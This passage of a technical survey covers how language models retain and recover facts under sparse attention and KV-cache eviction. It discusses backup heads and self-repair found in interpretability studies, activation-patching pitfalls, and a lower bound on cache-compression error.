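Some recent models are designed without separate copies for each head. *HISA* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3.2 as storing a single key-value entry per token in each layer, which all the layer's query heads read. A small scoring component called an indexer selects tokens for the whole layer, and attention reads only those. *IndexCache* (2026) puts the number selected at 2,048. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first merges every few tokens into one entry and then makes a similar selection, also for all heads together. Because the heads in such a layer share both the entries and the selection, the effective number of independent heads is exactly 1.

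Models share one selection across a group of heads largely because this limits how many entries the group must read. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) calculates that number for heads that each make their own selection. If eight heads each select 2% of 100,000 tokens, the group must read 2,000 entries when the selections coincide and up to 16,000 when they don't. Sharing the selection keeps the number at 2,000.

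Layers can share as well. DeepSeek-V3.2 runs a separate indexer in every layer, so the next layer may still read a token that one layer misses. IndexCache reduces this protection by letting some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) proposes a different schedule, in which layers never reuse a selection more than a few indexer runs old. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) builds both kinds of sharing into the model. Some of its layers create their own long-range entries, others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own choice among them, and others reuse both the entries and the choice. Its long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with 262,144 in Granite 4.1 30B. Lower numerical precision accounts for some of that difference, but the smaller cache clearly leaves much less room for spare copies.

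A selection shared by all heads can include a token that only one head needs, if that head gives it enough attention. According to IndexCache, the indexer is first trained to match the combined attention of all the main heads. Suppose it did so perfectly in a layer with 128 query heads. Average attention weights sum to 1, so fewer than 2,048 tokens can have an average weight above 1/2,048, and all of them fit into the 2,048-token selection. A token exceeds that average if one head gives it more than 6.25% of its attention, even if the other 127 ignore it. The number in "The code is 4729" would normally exceed this threshold easily, but a fact that several heads each attend to weakly might not.

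Tests so far agree with this. Zhang and Chen found no loss on multi-key retrieval in DeepSeek-V3.2 or LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, which both select individual tokens. The models that lost accuracy select whole blocks, and most of them make a separate selection for each KV head. Zhang and Chen attribute the loss to averaging a block's keys, which hides a single distinctive token. Suppose the needle's attention score is $\Delta$ above its neighbours', and every token in a competing block scores $\delta$ above those neighbours. In a block of $L$ tokens, ranking by actual attention places the needle's block higher whenever $\Delta > \delta + \ln L$. But ranking by the average over $w$ tokens places the competitor higher whenever $\Delta < w\delta$. With $L = 64$, $w = 32$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the selector drops the needle for any $\Delta$ between 4.7 and 16, although attention would have found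 it. One accurate selection shared by all heads therefore seems safer than many separate selections with the same flaw.

It is less clear how much heads and layers agree on which tokens matter. *You Only Index Once* (2026) shares one selection of tokens across layers and reports prediction losses within about 0.006 of full attention on books, scientific papers and code. But average loss depends mostly on ordinary words, so a model could fail at rare retrievals without changing it much. The layers in that model also share their keys and values, which makes them more likely to agree. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) finds that the most important 1% of tokens changes substantially between layers, and that heads in the same layer rank tokens differently. *QASparse* (2026) finds that heads agree most about their highest-ranked tokens and less further down the list, which may be why a large shared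 selection works.

Mistakes in selection are also easier to recover from than mistakes in eviction, because selection deletes nothing. Deleting a shared entry would remove the token from every head in the layer at once, and from every other layer that reuses the entry. Wang and colleagues did not test models with shared entries, where separate draws for each head are impossible. One could still run a planted-fact experiment on these models by deleting the fact one layer at a time.

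## Whether other heads take over when one is removed

Counting surviving copies assumes that the remaining heads go on working as before, but they may not. In the early worked example, two heads wrote 8.44 and 3.0 units of the signal for "4729". If the first head fails and the other still writes 3.0, the model is relying on existing redundancy. If the other head is in a later layer and increases its output to 7.0, researchers call the change self-repair. The loss is then 4.44 units instead of 8.44, so someone who had measured only the intact model would have underestimated how much of the signal would survive.

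The compensating head's weights stay the same during self-repair. It behaves differently because the residual stream no longer contains the removed head's output. All heads in a layer read the same input, so only later layers can respond to the removal.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-documented case came from the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence about Mary and John and has to end it with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* measures success by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's.

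Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Their attention weight from the last token to that name averages 0.59. To check that these heads copy, the researchers passed names through the part of each head that determines what it writes. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers".

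Before the knockout, four of the eight heads already behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John", the wrong name. So some of the heads had to change their behaviour before they could help.

### Heads that stop pushing the answer down

GPT-2 small also has two heads that lower the score of the name that the name movers copy. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what one of these heads does on ordinary text, but not why models form such heads. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The late-layer head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its score, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything this head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text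 remained.

Copy suppression produces self-repair almost as a side effect. Suppose the name movers raise the score of "Mary" by 5 and the suppressing heads lower it by 2, for a total of 3. Removing the name movers leaves nothing to suppress, so the total becomes 0. The score has fallen by 3 instead of 5, and the difference of 2 counts as self-repair, although no head is raising the score of "Mary" any more.

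To find out how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues compared what each later component contributed to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share of self-repair due to component $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two suppressing heads accounted for 39%, and backup heads supplied much of the rest. Unlike the suppressing heads, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it and more when the name movers are removed.

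It is still unclear what backup heads respond to. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary" barely changed what most backup heads did, so they must depend largely on something else in that output.

A backup head provides another route from the context to the answer for a fact like "4729". When a suppressing head stops suppressing, this helps only if some other head still carries the number to the answer.

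### The Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that dropout could cause backup behaviour. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, so the network learns not to depend too much on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

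"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" tested a model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with that layer's output for other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

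After ablations in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost score. But this figure also includes the contribution of late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score and lowered it less after the ablation. Their contribution grew as the ablated layer got deeper. The response was most predictable after ablations at layer 23 of 32, when almost all of it came from feed-forward layers, not from other heads.

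The prompts also tested knowledge from training. The word "baseball" did not appear in the context, so no head could have copied it from there. The experiment shows that a model can partly restore the score of a fact it has learned, which is weaker evidence that a second head would copy a number from the prompt.

### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They start from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token without the help of later components. They then replace the head's output with what it produced for an unrelated text, and define

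$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, which drops to about zero when the researchers replace its output. If nothing else responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed.

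One study removed the heads of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, one at a time and measured the effect on a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, removal lowered the correct token's logit on average by less than the head's direct effect, and tests on other models gave similar results. The repair was rarely complete and varied a great deal from token to token. Removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. For other heads with large direct effects, a head's contribution to a token was not clearly related to the damage from removing it.

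Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B appeared to be repaired, although the model has no later attention or feed-forward layer that could compensate for them. The explanation is normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything else in the stream counts for more:

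$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, an $S/S'$ of only 1.02 makes the first term +0.30 and the second −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so self-repair is 0.29, almost the same as in the example above.

This kind of repair does very little to restore the answer's lead, however, because the rescaling also raises the competing tokens' scores. Suppose "4729" has a logit of 15 and "8316" has a logit of 12 that doesn't depend on the head, so the gap between them is 3. Ablating the head would reduce the gap to 2.5 without rescaling, and rescaling brings it back only to 2.55. By the formula, 58% of the head's effect has come back, but the gap has recovered only a tenth of what it lost. Rescaling also can't change which token scores highest, because it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number.

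Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% of self-repair to normalisation in their description, but their calculation divides by the head's direct effect instead. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% would be 0.09 by the description and 0.15 by the calculation. They limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% and present the result as a rough indication.

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe resembles copy suppression but occurs in individual feed-forward neurons. These neurons normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and they cancel less of it after an ablation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons helped depended on the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful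 for more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda don't report what share of the total compensation comes from these neurons, because small changes to the experimental setup could have changed the figure. Many other neurons also respond slightly, some adding to the compensation and some reducing it.

### Why a model would have backup heads

Self-repair seems wasteful, since nobody removes heads from a model in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates the residual stream to bring it closer to the answer. Several heads may be able to copy a name when the residual stream indicates that one is needed. The first to activate copies the name and perhaps also writes a signal that the copying is done, so later heads don't repeat it. If researchers ablate the first head, the residual stream still indicates that a name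 is needed, and a later head copies it.

Two observations support this account, on which backup name movers are ordinary copying heads that happen to come after the name movers. They copy names in ordinary text even with no ablation. They also started copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

The hypothesis doesn't fit every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda mention, without giving data, that induction heads and the heads they rely on don't seem to be repaired. That matters here because a model may need induction heads to write the later digits of a code. Rushing and Nanda also measure only direct effects on the output, so their results don't cover what happens when an early head stops supplying information to later ones.

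Kamath and colleagues did see signs of compensation, however, when they stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from copying a name.

### Layers that correct each other in normal use

Some of what looks like a response to removing a head also happens when no head is removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tended to partly oppose what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite.

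Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer's output causes the next layer's response by changing how much of that output reached the next layer. When they doubled it, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in a similar direction to the missing output, especially early in the network.

The correction is selective. Among the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer cancelled some almost entirely and strengthened others by about half. If a layer writes 4 units in a direction that the next layer cancels, removing the first layer changes nothing in that direction, because those 4 units would have disappeared anyway. Researchers running an ablation study could mistake this for repair or for evidence that the first layer was unimportant.

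Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They didn't test this idea directly, but corrections were most frequent for tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on what surrounds them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". The number of corrections also rose by about one for every thousand tokens of context.

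Feed-forward layers seem to make most of the corrections, so here too, one head is not replacing another. The pattern also can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families in which the researchers did not find it.

### Recovery from damaged text

A model may also recover when its input is damaged. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only models to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then erased or replaced some of the numbers. They also deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences, in prompts to five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Both kinds of model often still gave the right answer, although the small ones were trained only on undamaged sequences.

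To find where the recovery happened, Garg and Beck replaced activations from the damaged run with those from the clean run, one position at a time. At the first layer of their ten-layer model, replacing the activation at a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing it at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions had more effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from the position where the model outputs the answer.

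They also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the small model, and accuracy barely changed. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on a particular set of heads in one layer. But the reported accuracy is an average over the layers they ablated. If ablating one layer of a ten-layer model reduced accuracy to zero and ablating any other layer had no effect, the average would fall by only a tenth.

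This kind of recovery relies on redundancy in the text. If the 6 is missing from 2, 4, 6, 8, the other numbers still determine what comes next. In the reading-comprehension prompts, Garg and Beck left the answer undamaged. A model can't reconstruct "4729" this way if its only occurrence is damaged. Garg and Beck also treat recovery from damaged input as distinct from repair after an internal ablation.

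### Work shared among many heads

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested models that read both images and text. They showed each model an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. To answer "red", the model has to use what it learned in training instead of what it sees. They used activation patching to find a small group of heads that promote the learned answer, then set the outputs of these heads to zero, one at a time and all together.

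| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by ablating the whole group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the most important single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could cause | 85.5% | 35.3% |

The 68.4% for Qwen-VL 7B corresponds to 145 of 212 answers. For 124 of those 145, ablating any one of the 21 heads left the answer unchanged. Testing the heads one by one would therefore have missed most of the group's effect. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, a single head accounted for much of the effect.

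The results can be explained without any head changing its behaviour when another is removed, although Lietzow and colleagues describe the answers that no single head could flip as "compensated". Each single-head removal lowered the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If the answer leads by 5 points and each of ten heads contributes 0.8, removing one leaves a lead of 4.2, while removing all ten puts the answer 3 points behind. This resembles the planted-fact experiment in Qwen3-4B, where two sets of copies together were far more useful than either alone.

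Answers based on the image were harder to disrupt. When the question asked for the colour in the image, ablating the same heads changed at most 7.5% of answers in any of the five models. When the researchers chose a new group of heads by changing the image instead of the question, ablating them flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of these answers. Reading from the context may therefore involve more parallel routes than recalling a fact, or the researchers may have missed some of the heads that do the reading.

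### Tests on one head and tests on groups

Two simple cases show why testing heads one at a time can fail. In the first, head A and head B can each deliver the whole of "4729", so the model needs only one of them. In the second, head A delivers "47" and head B delivers "29", so the model needs both. Researchers can test heads by removing them from a run that works, or by restoring their correct outputs in a run where both carry the wrong number.

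| Intervention | A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | correct | wrong |
| Remove B | correct | wrong |
| Remove both | wrong | wrong |
| Restore A | correct | wrong |
| Restore B | correct | wrong |
| Restore both | correct | correct |

If either of two heads is enough on its own, removing one has no effect, and a researcher could dismiss both even though each is a working route. The researcher could make the same mistake when both heads are needed, because restoring only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore treat restoring a component as a test of sufficiency and removing it as a separate test of necessity. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same mismatch between sufficiency and necessity for an idealised model with any number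 of redundant components.

Restoring a component can also hide an earlier component that it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head copied. A researcher who ran only this test would overlook the head, although the model can't produce the answer without it.

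Testing every combination isn't practical, because the 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B form about two million possible groups. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a shortcut that combines the two tests. They classify a connection as part of an "or" group if it matters only when they restore it, and as part of an "and" group if it matters only when they remove it. If it matters in both tests, they treat its effect as additive.

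For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the "or" groups almost always joined heads with the same function, while the "and" groups usually joined heads with different functions. Additive groups contributed much more to the output than either of the other two types. However, if one test selects many more connections than the other, additive connections end up in the wrong class.

Researchers also can't tell from the labels whether self-repair has occurred. Two heads form an "or" group if both always deliver the number, but also if one is a backup that responds only when the other fails. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record what the remaining head writes before and after the removal, as McDougall and colleagues did.

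Even tests that remove heads in groups can miss part of what a model uses for a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* compared the effects of removing the same heads from the full model and from a version reduced to the 26 heads identified in the paper. If the model used only those 26 for the task, the removals should have affected both versions equally. This was the case for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

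### Whether repair would also occur under eviction

None of these experiments deleted cache entries, and eviction differs from ablation in ways that affect repair. Most basically, ablating one head leaves every other head's cache intact. A backup name mover can recover the answer only because it can still attend to "Mary", but eviction may also delete the name from the backup's cache.

Backup heads can therefore add to the number of routes $k$ in the earlier bound, but each still needs its own surviving copy of the token. In models whose layers share cache entries, a later head may lose access to the token when the head it would replace does.

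The repair studies also removed less than compression does, usually one head or one layer and often at a single position. At 90% compression, an average token is missing from nine tenths of the heads for the whole answer.

The most relevant evidence so far suggests that other heads don't compensate enough to preserve retrieval. When Wang and colleagues kept a planted fact in only one KV head per layer, Qwen3-4B almost never retrieved it. The model was free to compensate, so these results already include any compensation that took place. When Lin and colleagues masked the active retrieval heads, other heads started to retrieve, but accuracy still fell to zero.

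A head that can no longer attend to a token still writes to the residual stream, as the worked example showed, and what it writes may determine how later layers respond. If its attention shifts to the first token of the prompt, it will probably write very little, much as if its output had been set to zero. If its attention shifts to ordinary words, the norm of the residual stream may not shrink, and the apparent repair from normalisation could disappear.

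It could also copy a wrong number, such as "8316" from elsewhere in the prompt. The two explanations of backup heads then lead to different predictions. If later heads stay inactive because an earlier one has signaled that the task is done, a wrong copy could also keep them inactive, which would make eviction more harmful than ablation. But if they attend less to whichever item an earlier head has copied, as McDougall and colleagues' analysis suggests, they would attend less to "8316" and might attend to "4729" instead. Copy suppression would also lower the score of "8316" if the suppressing head still had that number in its own cache.

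## Whether the evidence also survives outside the tokens that first stated it

Heads can compensate for one another only while the fact is still readable somewhere, though not necessarily at the token that first stated it. The Global Eviction Ratio and the reachability graph cover only the original tokens, so they can miss two kinds of copy. A later token may have attended to "4729" before the original tokens were deleted, so its own keys and values may carry the number. The model may also have written the number again, which creates new cache entries.

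### Copies in the cache entries of later tokens

In the two-layer network from the comparison of tracing methods, a later token can hold a copy of the number. Suppose the model prefills "4729" and the full stop, and the software then evicts "4729" from every head in both layers before "Answer:" arrives. Each layer computes its cache entries from the residual stream entering it, so the first layer caches the full stop before any head has read the number, and the second layer caches it afterwards.

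| Token | Number signal behind its layer 1 entry | Number signal behind its layer 2 entry |
|---|---|---|
| "4729" | 10 | 20 |
| "." | 0 | 8 |

Eviction removes the top row, so GER is 1. "Answer:" receives nothing in layer 1, but in layer 2 it receives 7.64 of the usual 12.18 units by reading the full stop's copy. This is the same amount as when attention knockout stopped it from reading "4729" directly. If the software had evicted "4729" before the model processed the full stop, "Answer:" would have received nothing.

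Label words, such as "positive" after a sample review, also seem to collect information in shallow layers and supply it to the prediction in deep ones. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Wang et al. (not the team behind Random Attention) that studied these words with attention knockout. If label words do work this way, a model might still use an example after eviction has removed the review, as long as the label remains.

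Khan and colleagues found a similar collecting step in Laya, a small model that chooses among options. Laya places a marker token before each option's name and description and scores the option at that marker. When the researchers moved each name to a different option's description, a version of Laya they had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name, and therefore the wrong description, on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking the markers from reading their own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 lowered this to 16.2%.

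They then patched in activations from runs with the names in their original places. From layer 16 on, restoring the markers' residual streams undid the effect of the swap, while restoring those of the descriptions or the question had no effect, so by that depth the markers held the information needed for the decision. Many heads helped collect this information, and ablating any single head changed the result by at most 8.8 points.

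Laya reads text in both directions and has no KV cache, so this is only indirect evidence about cache eviction. Its markers come before the names they read, which would be impossible in a model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones.

One condition in the planted-fact experiment comes closer to the case of interest. Wang and colleagues evicted "Let zq = 4729" from every head, but only after later tokens had been able to attend to it. The cache evicts every 64 tokens once it is full, and only 15 evictions took place in the 1,536 tokens between the fact and the question, so about 600 tokens must have had full access to the fact before the first eviction. Each head should still have held roughly 40% of those tokens when the question came.

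The model never reproduced the value, and its average log-probability of −13.59 was worse than the −9.2 expected from guessing uniformly among four-digit numbers. So the later tokens held no copy that the model could use, possibly because they were scripted mathematical reasoning unrelated to zq.

### Whether the correlation with hallucination rules out copying

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues need to assume that little copying took place, and they infer this from the correlation between GER and hallucination near 90% compression. The inference is circular, as already described, and it is also weak because compression deletes copies too.

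Suppose every answer token has one copy on a later token, and the eight heads in a layer delete entries independently. At 70% compression, all eight heads delete the original 6% of the time, and they delete both the original and the copy 0.3% of the time. At 90%, the figures are 43% and 19%. Hallucination would therefore still rise steeply with GER even though every answer has a copy, and the correlation would look much the same without copying.

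The test passages also made copying unlikely. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues wrote them with as little redundancy as possible, so that a model could not recover an answer by accident after heavy eviction. In the main condition, the question came after pruning, so the model had no cue about which facts to copy into the passage's later tokens. Copying might be common when the question comes first, even if it was rare here. Their footnote also rules out only perfect copies, and a partial copy that preserves "47" would improve a guess.

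The paper's second condition, which supplies a list of candidate questions before pruning, could test whether copying matters. If the list comes before the passage, later passage tokens can pick out and copy the answers. If it comes after, the list's own tokens can do so. If copying matters, hallucination should be lower in this condition at the same GER. The paper reports a milder failure near 90% compression when the pruning method knows the questions, but such pruning also keeps different tokens, so the comparison would have to match examples by GER.

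A more direct experiment would delete only the answer tokens after prefill, then repeat the run with later tokens blocked from ever reading them. Any difference in accuracy between the two runs would come from copies of the answer that later tokens stored during prefill.

### When the question is already in the prompt

Question tokens that follow a passage are a likely place for copies of its information, because they can attend to the whole passage and they determine what the model needs from it. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* used this arrangement for a different purpose. The model processed a passage and a question, about 1,920 tokens in all, with a full cache. An eviction rule then cut the cache to a fixed number of positions, which were the same in every head.

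None of the seven rules worked by itself. On Qwen2.5-3B, the best of them had an F1 score of 0.038, compared with 0.315 for the full cache. Reserving a tenth of the cache for the first tokens of the prompt and another tenth for the last tokens raised most scores to near the full-cache level. At 256 positions, this recovered 69% to 90% of the full-cache score across seven models.

Random eviction is the most informative of the seven rules here because it drops tokens without regard to whether they contain the answer. The table also gives the share of unprotected tokens that survive, calculated from the cache size.

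| Positions kept | Unprotected tokens that survive | F1 with random eviction | Share of full-cache F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5% | 0.225 | 71% |
| 256 | 11% | 0.250 | 79% |
| 512 | 22% | 0.289 | 92% |

With a 256-position cache, a three-token answer that appears once in the middle of the passage would survive intact about 0.1% of the time. Yet the model kept 79% of its score, and halving the cache again lowered the score only slightly. Most of that score is therefore very unlikely to have come from reading the original answer tokens.

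Copies of the evidence on the protected question tokens are one possible explanation. Another is that generation software normally takes the first token of the answer from the prefill pass, before anything has been removed, and many answers are short. Some passages also state the answer more than once. Finally, nearly half the questions come from datasets based on Wikipedia, so the model may know some of the answers from training. Running the questions without the passages would show how much that knowledge contributes.

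Results are much worse when the fact can't be guessed. In a needle test with 64,000 tokens, random eviction with 8,192 positions kept about a tenth of the unprotected tokens, and Qwen3-4B recovered only 14.9% of its full-cache score. That is roughly the score expected if the model could use the needle only when the original tokens survived. The comparison is loose because the model and prompt length differ from those in the table, but the result fits what Gu and colleagues suggest about isolated facts such as passwords.

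Protecting the end of the prompt also preserves the question and the markers that tell the model to start its answer, and the paper attributes the recovery to this. Under random eviction, 54.7% of four-token sequences in the output were repeats without protection, compared with 0.4% with protection, so the unprotected model had stopped producing normal text. One could separate this explanation from the possibility that the question tokens hold copies of the evidence by replacing their cache entries with entries from a run in which they could not attend to the passage. This would preserve the question but remove any copies.

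### Reasoning that restates what it needs

A model that reasons at length can also preserve a result by restating it. Wang and colleagues examined this with a control for Random Attention. Like Random Attention, the control keeps the prompt and evicts other tokens at random, but it evicts the same tokens from every head.

| Entries per head | Separate draw for each head | One draw for all heads |
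|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| 512 | 78.9% | 78.8% |

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 barely changes, even though the shared draw leaves far fewer distinct tokens in the cache, as the earlier comparison of eviction methods showed.

Restatement can explain why. Suppose the model has written an intermediate result three times, and the statements have since gone through 2, 6 and 12 evictions. A token has about a 0.94 chance of surviving each eviction, so the statements survive with probabilities 0.88, 0.69 and 0.48. At least one survives 98% of the time, and if the heads share a draw, it survives in every head. With separate draws, a statement could also survive in some of the remaining 2% of cases, but often in only a few heads, which may be too few for the model to use it, judging by the planted-fact experiment.

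Other results from the same study fit this explanation. Keeping the reasoning in contiguous blocks of up to 64 tokens, instead of scattered single tokens, did not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell only with blocks of 256 tokens, when the budget allowed just two or four blocks per head. So few blocks cover only a few places in the text and can easily miss every statement of a result. Keeping only the prompt and the most recent tokens still gave 84.3% accuracy, even though all the older reasoning was gone.

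Wang and colleagues inferred restatement from these results rather than measuring it. They credit Cai and colleagues (2025) with documenting it in reasoning text, and say they don't know how often a model needs a value it last stated more than a full budget ago. Hidden copies could produce the same results, because the recent tokens attended to the older text before its eviction and may carry its content in their own cache entries. To distinguish restatement from hidden copies, one could discard the cache, feed the prompt and the recent text back in as a new prompt, and let the model continue. If it did equally well, the visible text would be enough.

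Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the harm from losing information. Qwen3-4B averaged 5,300 tokens per MATH500 problem with the full cache and 7,100 with Random Attention. Some of the extra text may be the model working out again what it had lost.

On a set of programming problems, TriAttention, which scores tokens, beat Random Attention by 2.3 points on Qwen3-14B and 2.8 points on Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues suggest that evidence in code may be less likely to survive outside the tokens that first stated it, because a program often defines a name once and uses it much later. They haven't tested this explanation.

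### The prompt is stated only once

The model may repeat its reasoning, but the question appears once, at the start. Wang and colleagues tested five eviction rules on Qwen3-4B, with and without a guarantee that the whole prompt would stay in the cache. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Eviction rule | MATH500, rule alone | MATH500, prompt kept | GPQA-Diamond, rule alone | GPQA-Diamond, prompt kept |
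|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% | 9.3% | 51.9% |
| Random, separate draws | 45.9% | 87.4% | 23.1% | 53.0% |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| VaSE | 80.9% | 81.2% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Full cache | 93.9% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Keeping the whole prompt helps more when the scoring method would otherwise evict more of it. R-KV already retained most of the prompt and gained almost nothing. SnapKV retained the least of the three scoring methods and gained over 12 points on both tests. When the whole prompt was kept, none of the scoring methods did better than random eviction.

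Some of the gain may come from something other than the question's content, because the two rules that don't score tokens also lose the attention sink at the start of the prompt. Losing it can disrupt a model whatever the question is. But SnapKV always keeps the sink tokens, so its 12-point gains must come from the rest of the prompt.

*Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* offers a reason why attention scores are a poor guide to which prompt tokens to keep. In a pilot with 30 questions, the first token received about 75% of the attention that went to the start of the prompt. The other tokens near the prompt's edges received about 0.41 times what uniform attention would have given them. A rule based on attention therefore keeps the first token and tends to discard the instructions after it.

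Protecting everything stated once is practical only while the prompt is short. In Wang and colleagues' programming tests, the longest prompts filled up to half of a 3,072-entry budget before any eviction rule applied. When the prompt is a long document, the software has to discard some of it, often without knowing what the user will ask.

### A lower bound for facts without copies

Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, prove that no method can avoid this problem in the worst case. They consider a single attention head with $2K$ cache entries, which a compressor must reduce to $K$. Unlike eviction, the compressor can create new keys and values and give them different weights, as long as no value is longer than $V$, the limit for the original values.

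Their hard case resembles a telephone directory. Each of the $2K$ keys has a matching query, and that query puts almost all its attention on the one right entry. The values $v_1, \dots, v_{2K}$ all have length $0.99V$, and the cosine similarity between any two is at most 0.9, so no value can stand in for another. The proof has four steps:

1. For any query, the compressed head's output is a weighted average of its $K$ stored values.
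2. Call lookup $i$ successful if this output is within $V/200$ of the right one. The output then has a dot product of at least $0.97V^2$ with $v_i$. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one stored value must also reach $0.97V^2$.
3. No stored value can do this for two lookups. Scaled to length 1, the two original values have a sum no longer than $\sqrt{3.8} \approx 1.949$, and a stored value that served both would need a sum of at least 1.960.
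4. At most $K$ of the $2K$ lookups can therefore succeed. Each of the others has a squared error above $(V/200)^2$, so the average over all lookups satisfies

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{2K} \left\|\text{output}_i - \text{compressed output}_i\right\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{V^2}{80{,}000}$$

A compressor without access to the question must produce one cache for all $2K$ possible questions. Since the average error is at least this large, the error for at least one question is too. Choosing entries at random doesn't help, because the bound holds for every possible compressed cache. If the compressor is given the question in advance, two entries are enough to reproduce the output exactly.

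The guaranteed error is tiny because the proof uses convenient constants and allows invented entries, but it doesn't shrink as the cache grows, as long as there are twice as many facts as entries. The same reasoning gives a much larger bound for ordinary eviction. When the right entry has been evicted, the output is an average of other original values, so it misses the right answer by about $0.1V$ or more. The average squared error is at least about $V^2/200$, 400 times the general bound.

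Copying facts onto later tokens does not get around the limit, which applies to any stored vectors up to length $V$, including mixtures of several facts. A head with $K$ entries still cannot answer $2K$ unrelated lookups. Several heads might, if each kept a different half of the entries, but the theorem does not cover this case. The planted-fact experiment also shows that a copy in a few heads can be too weak.

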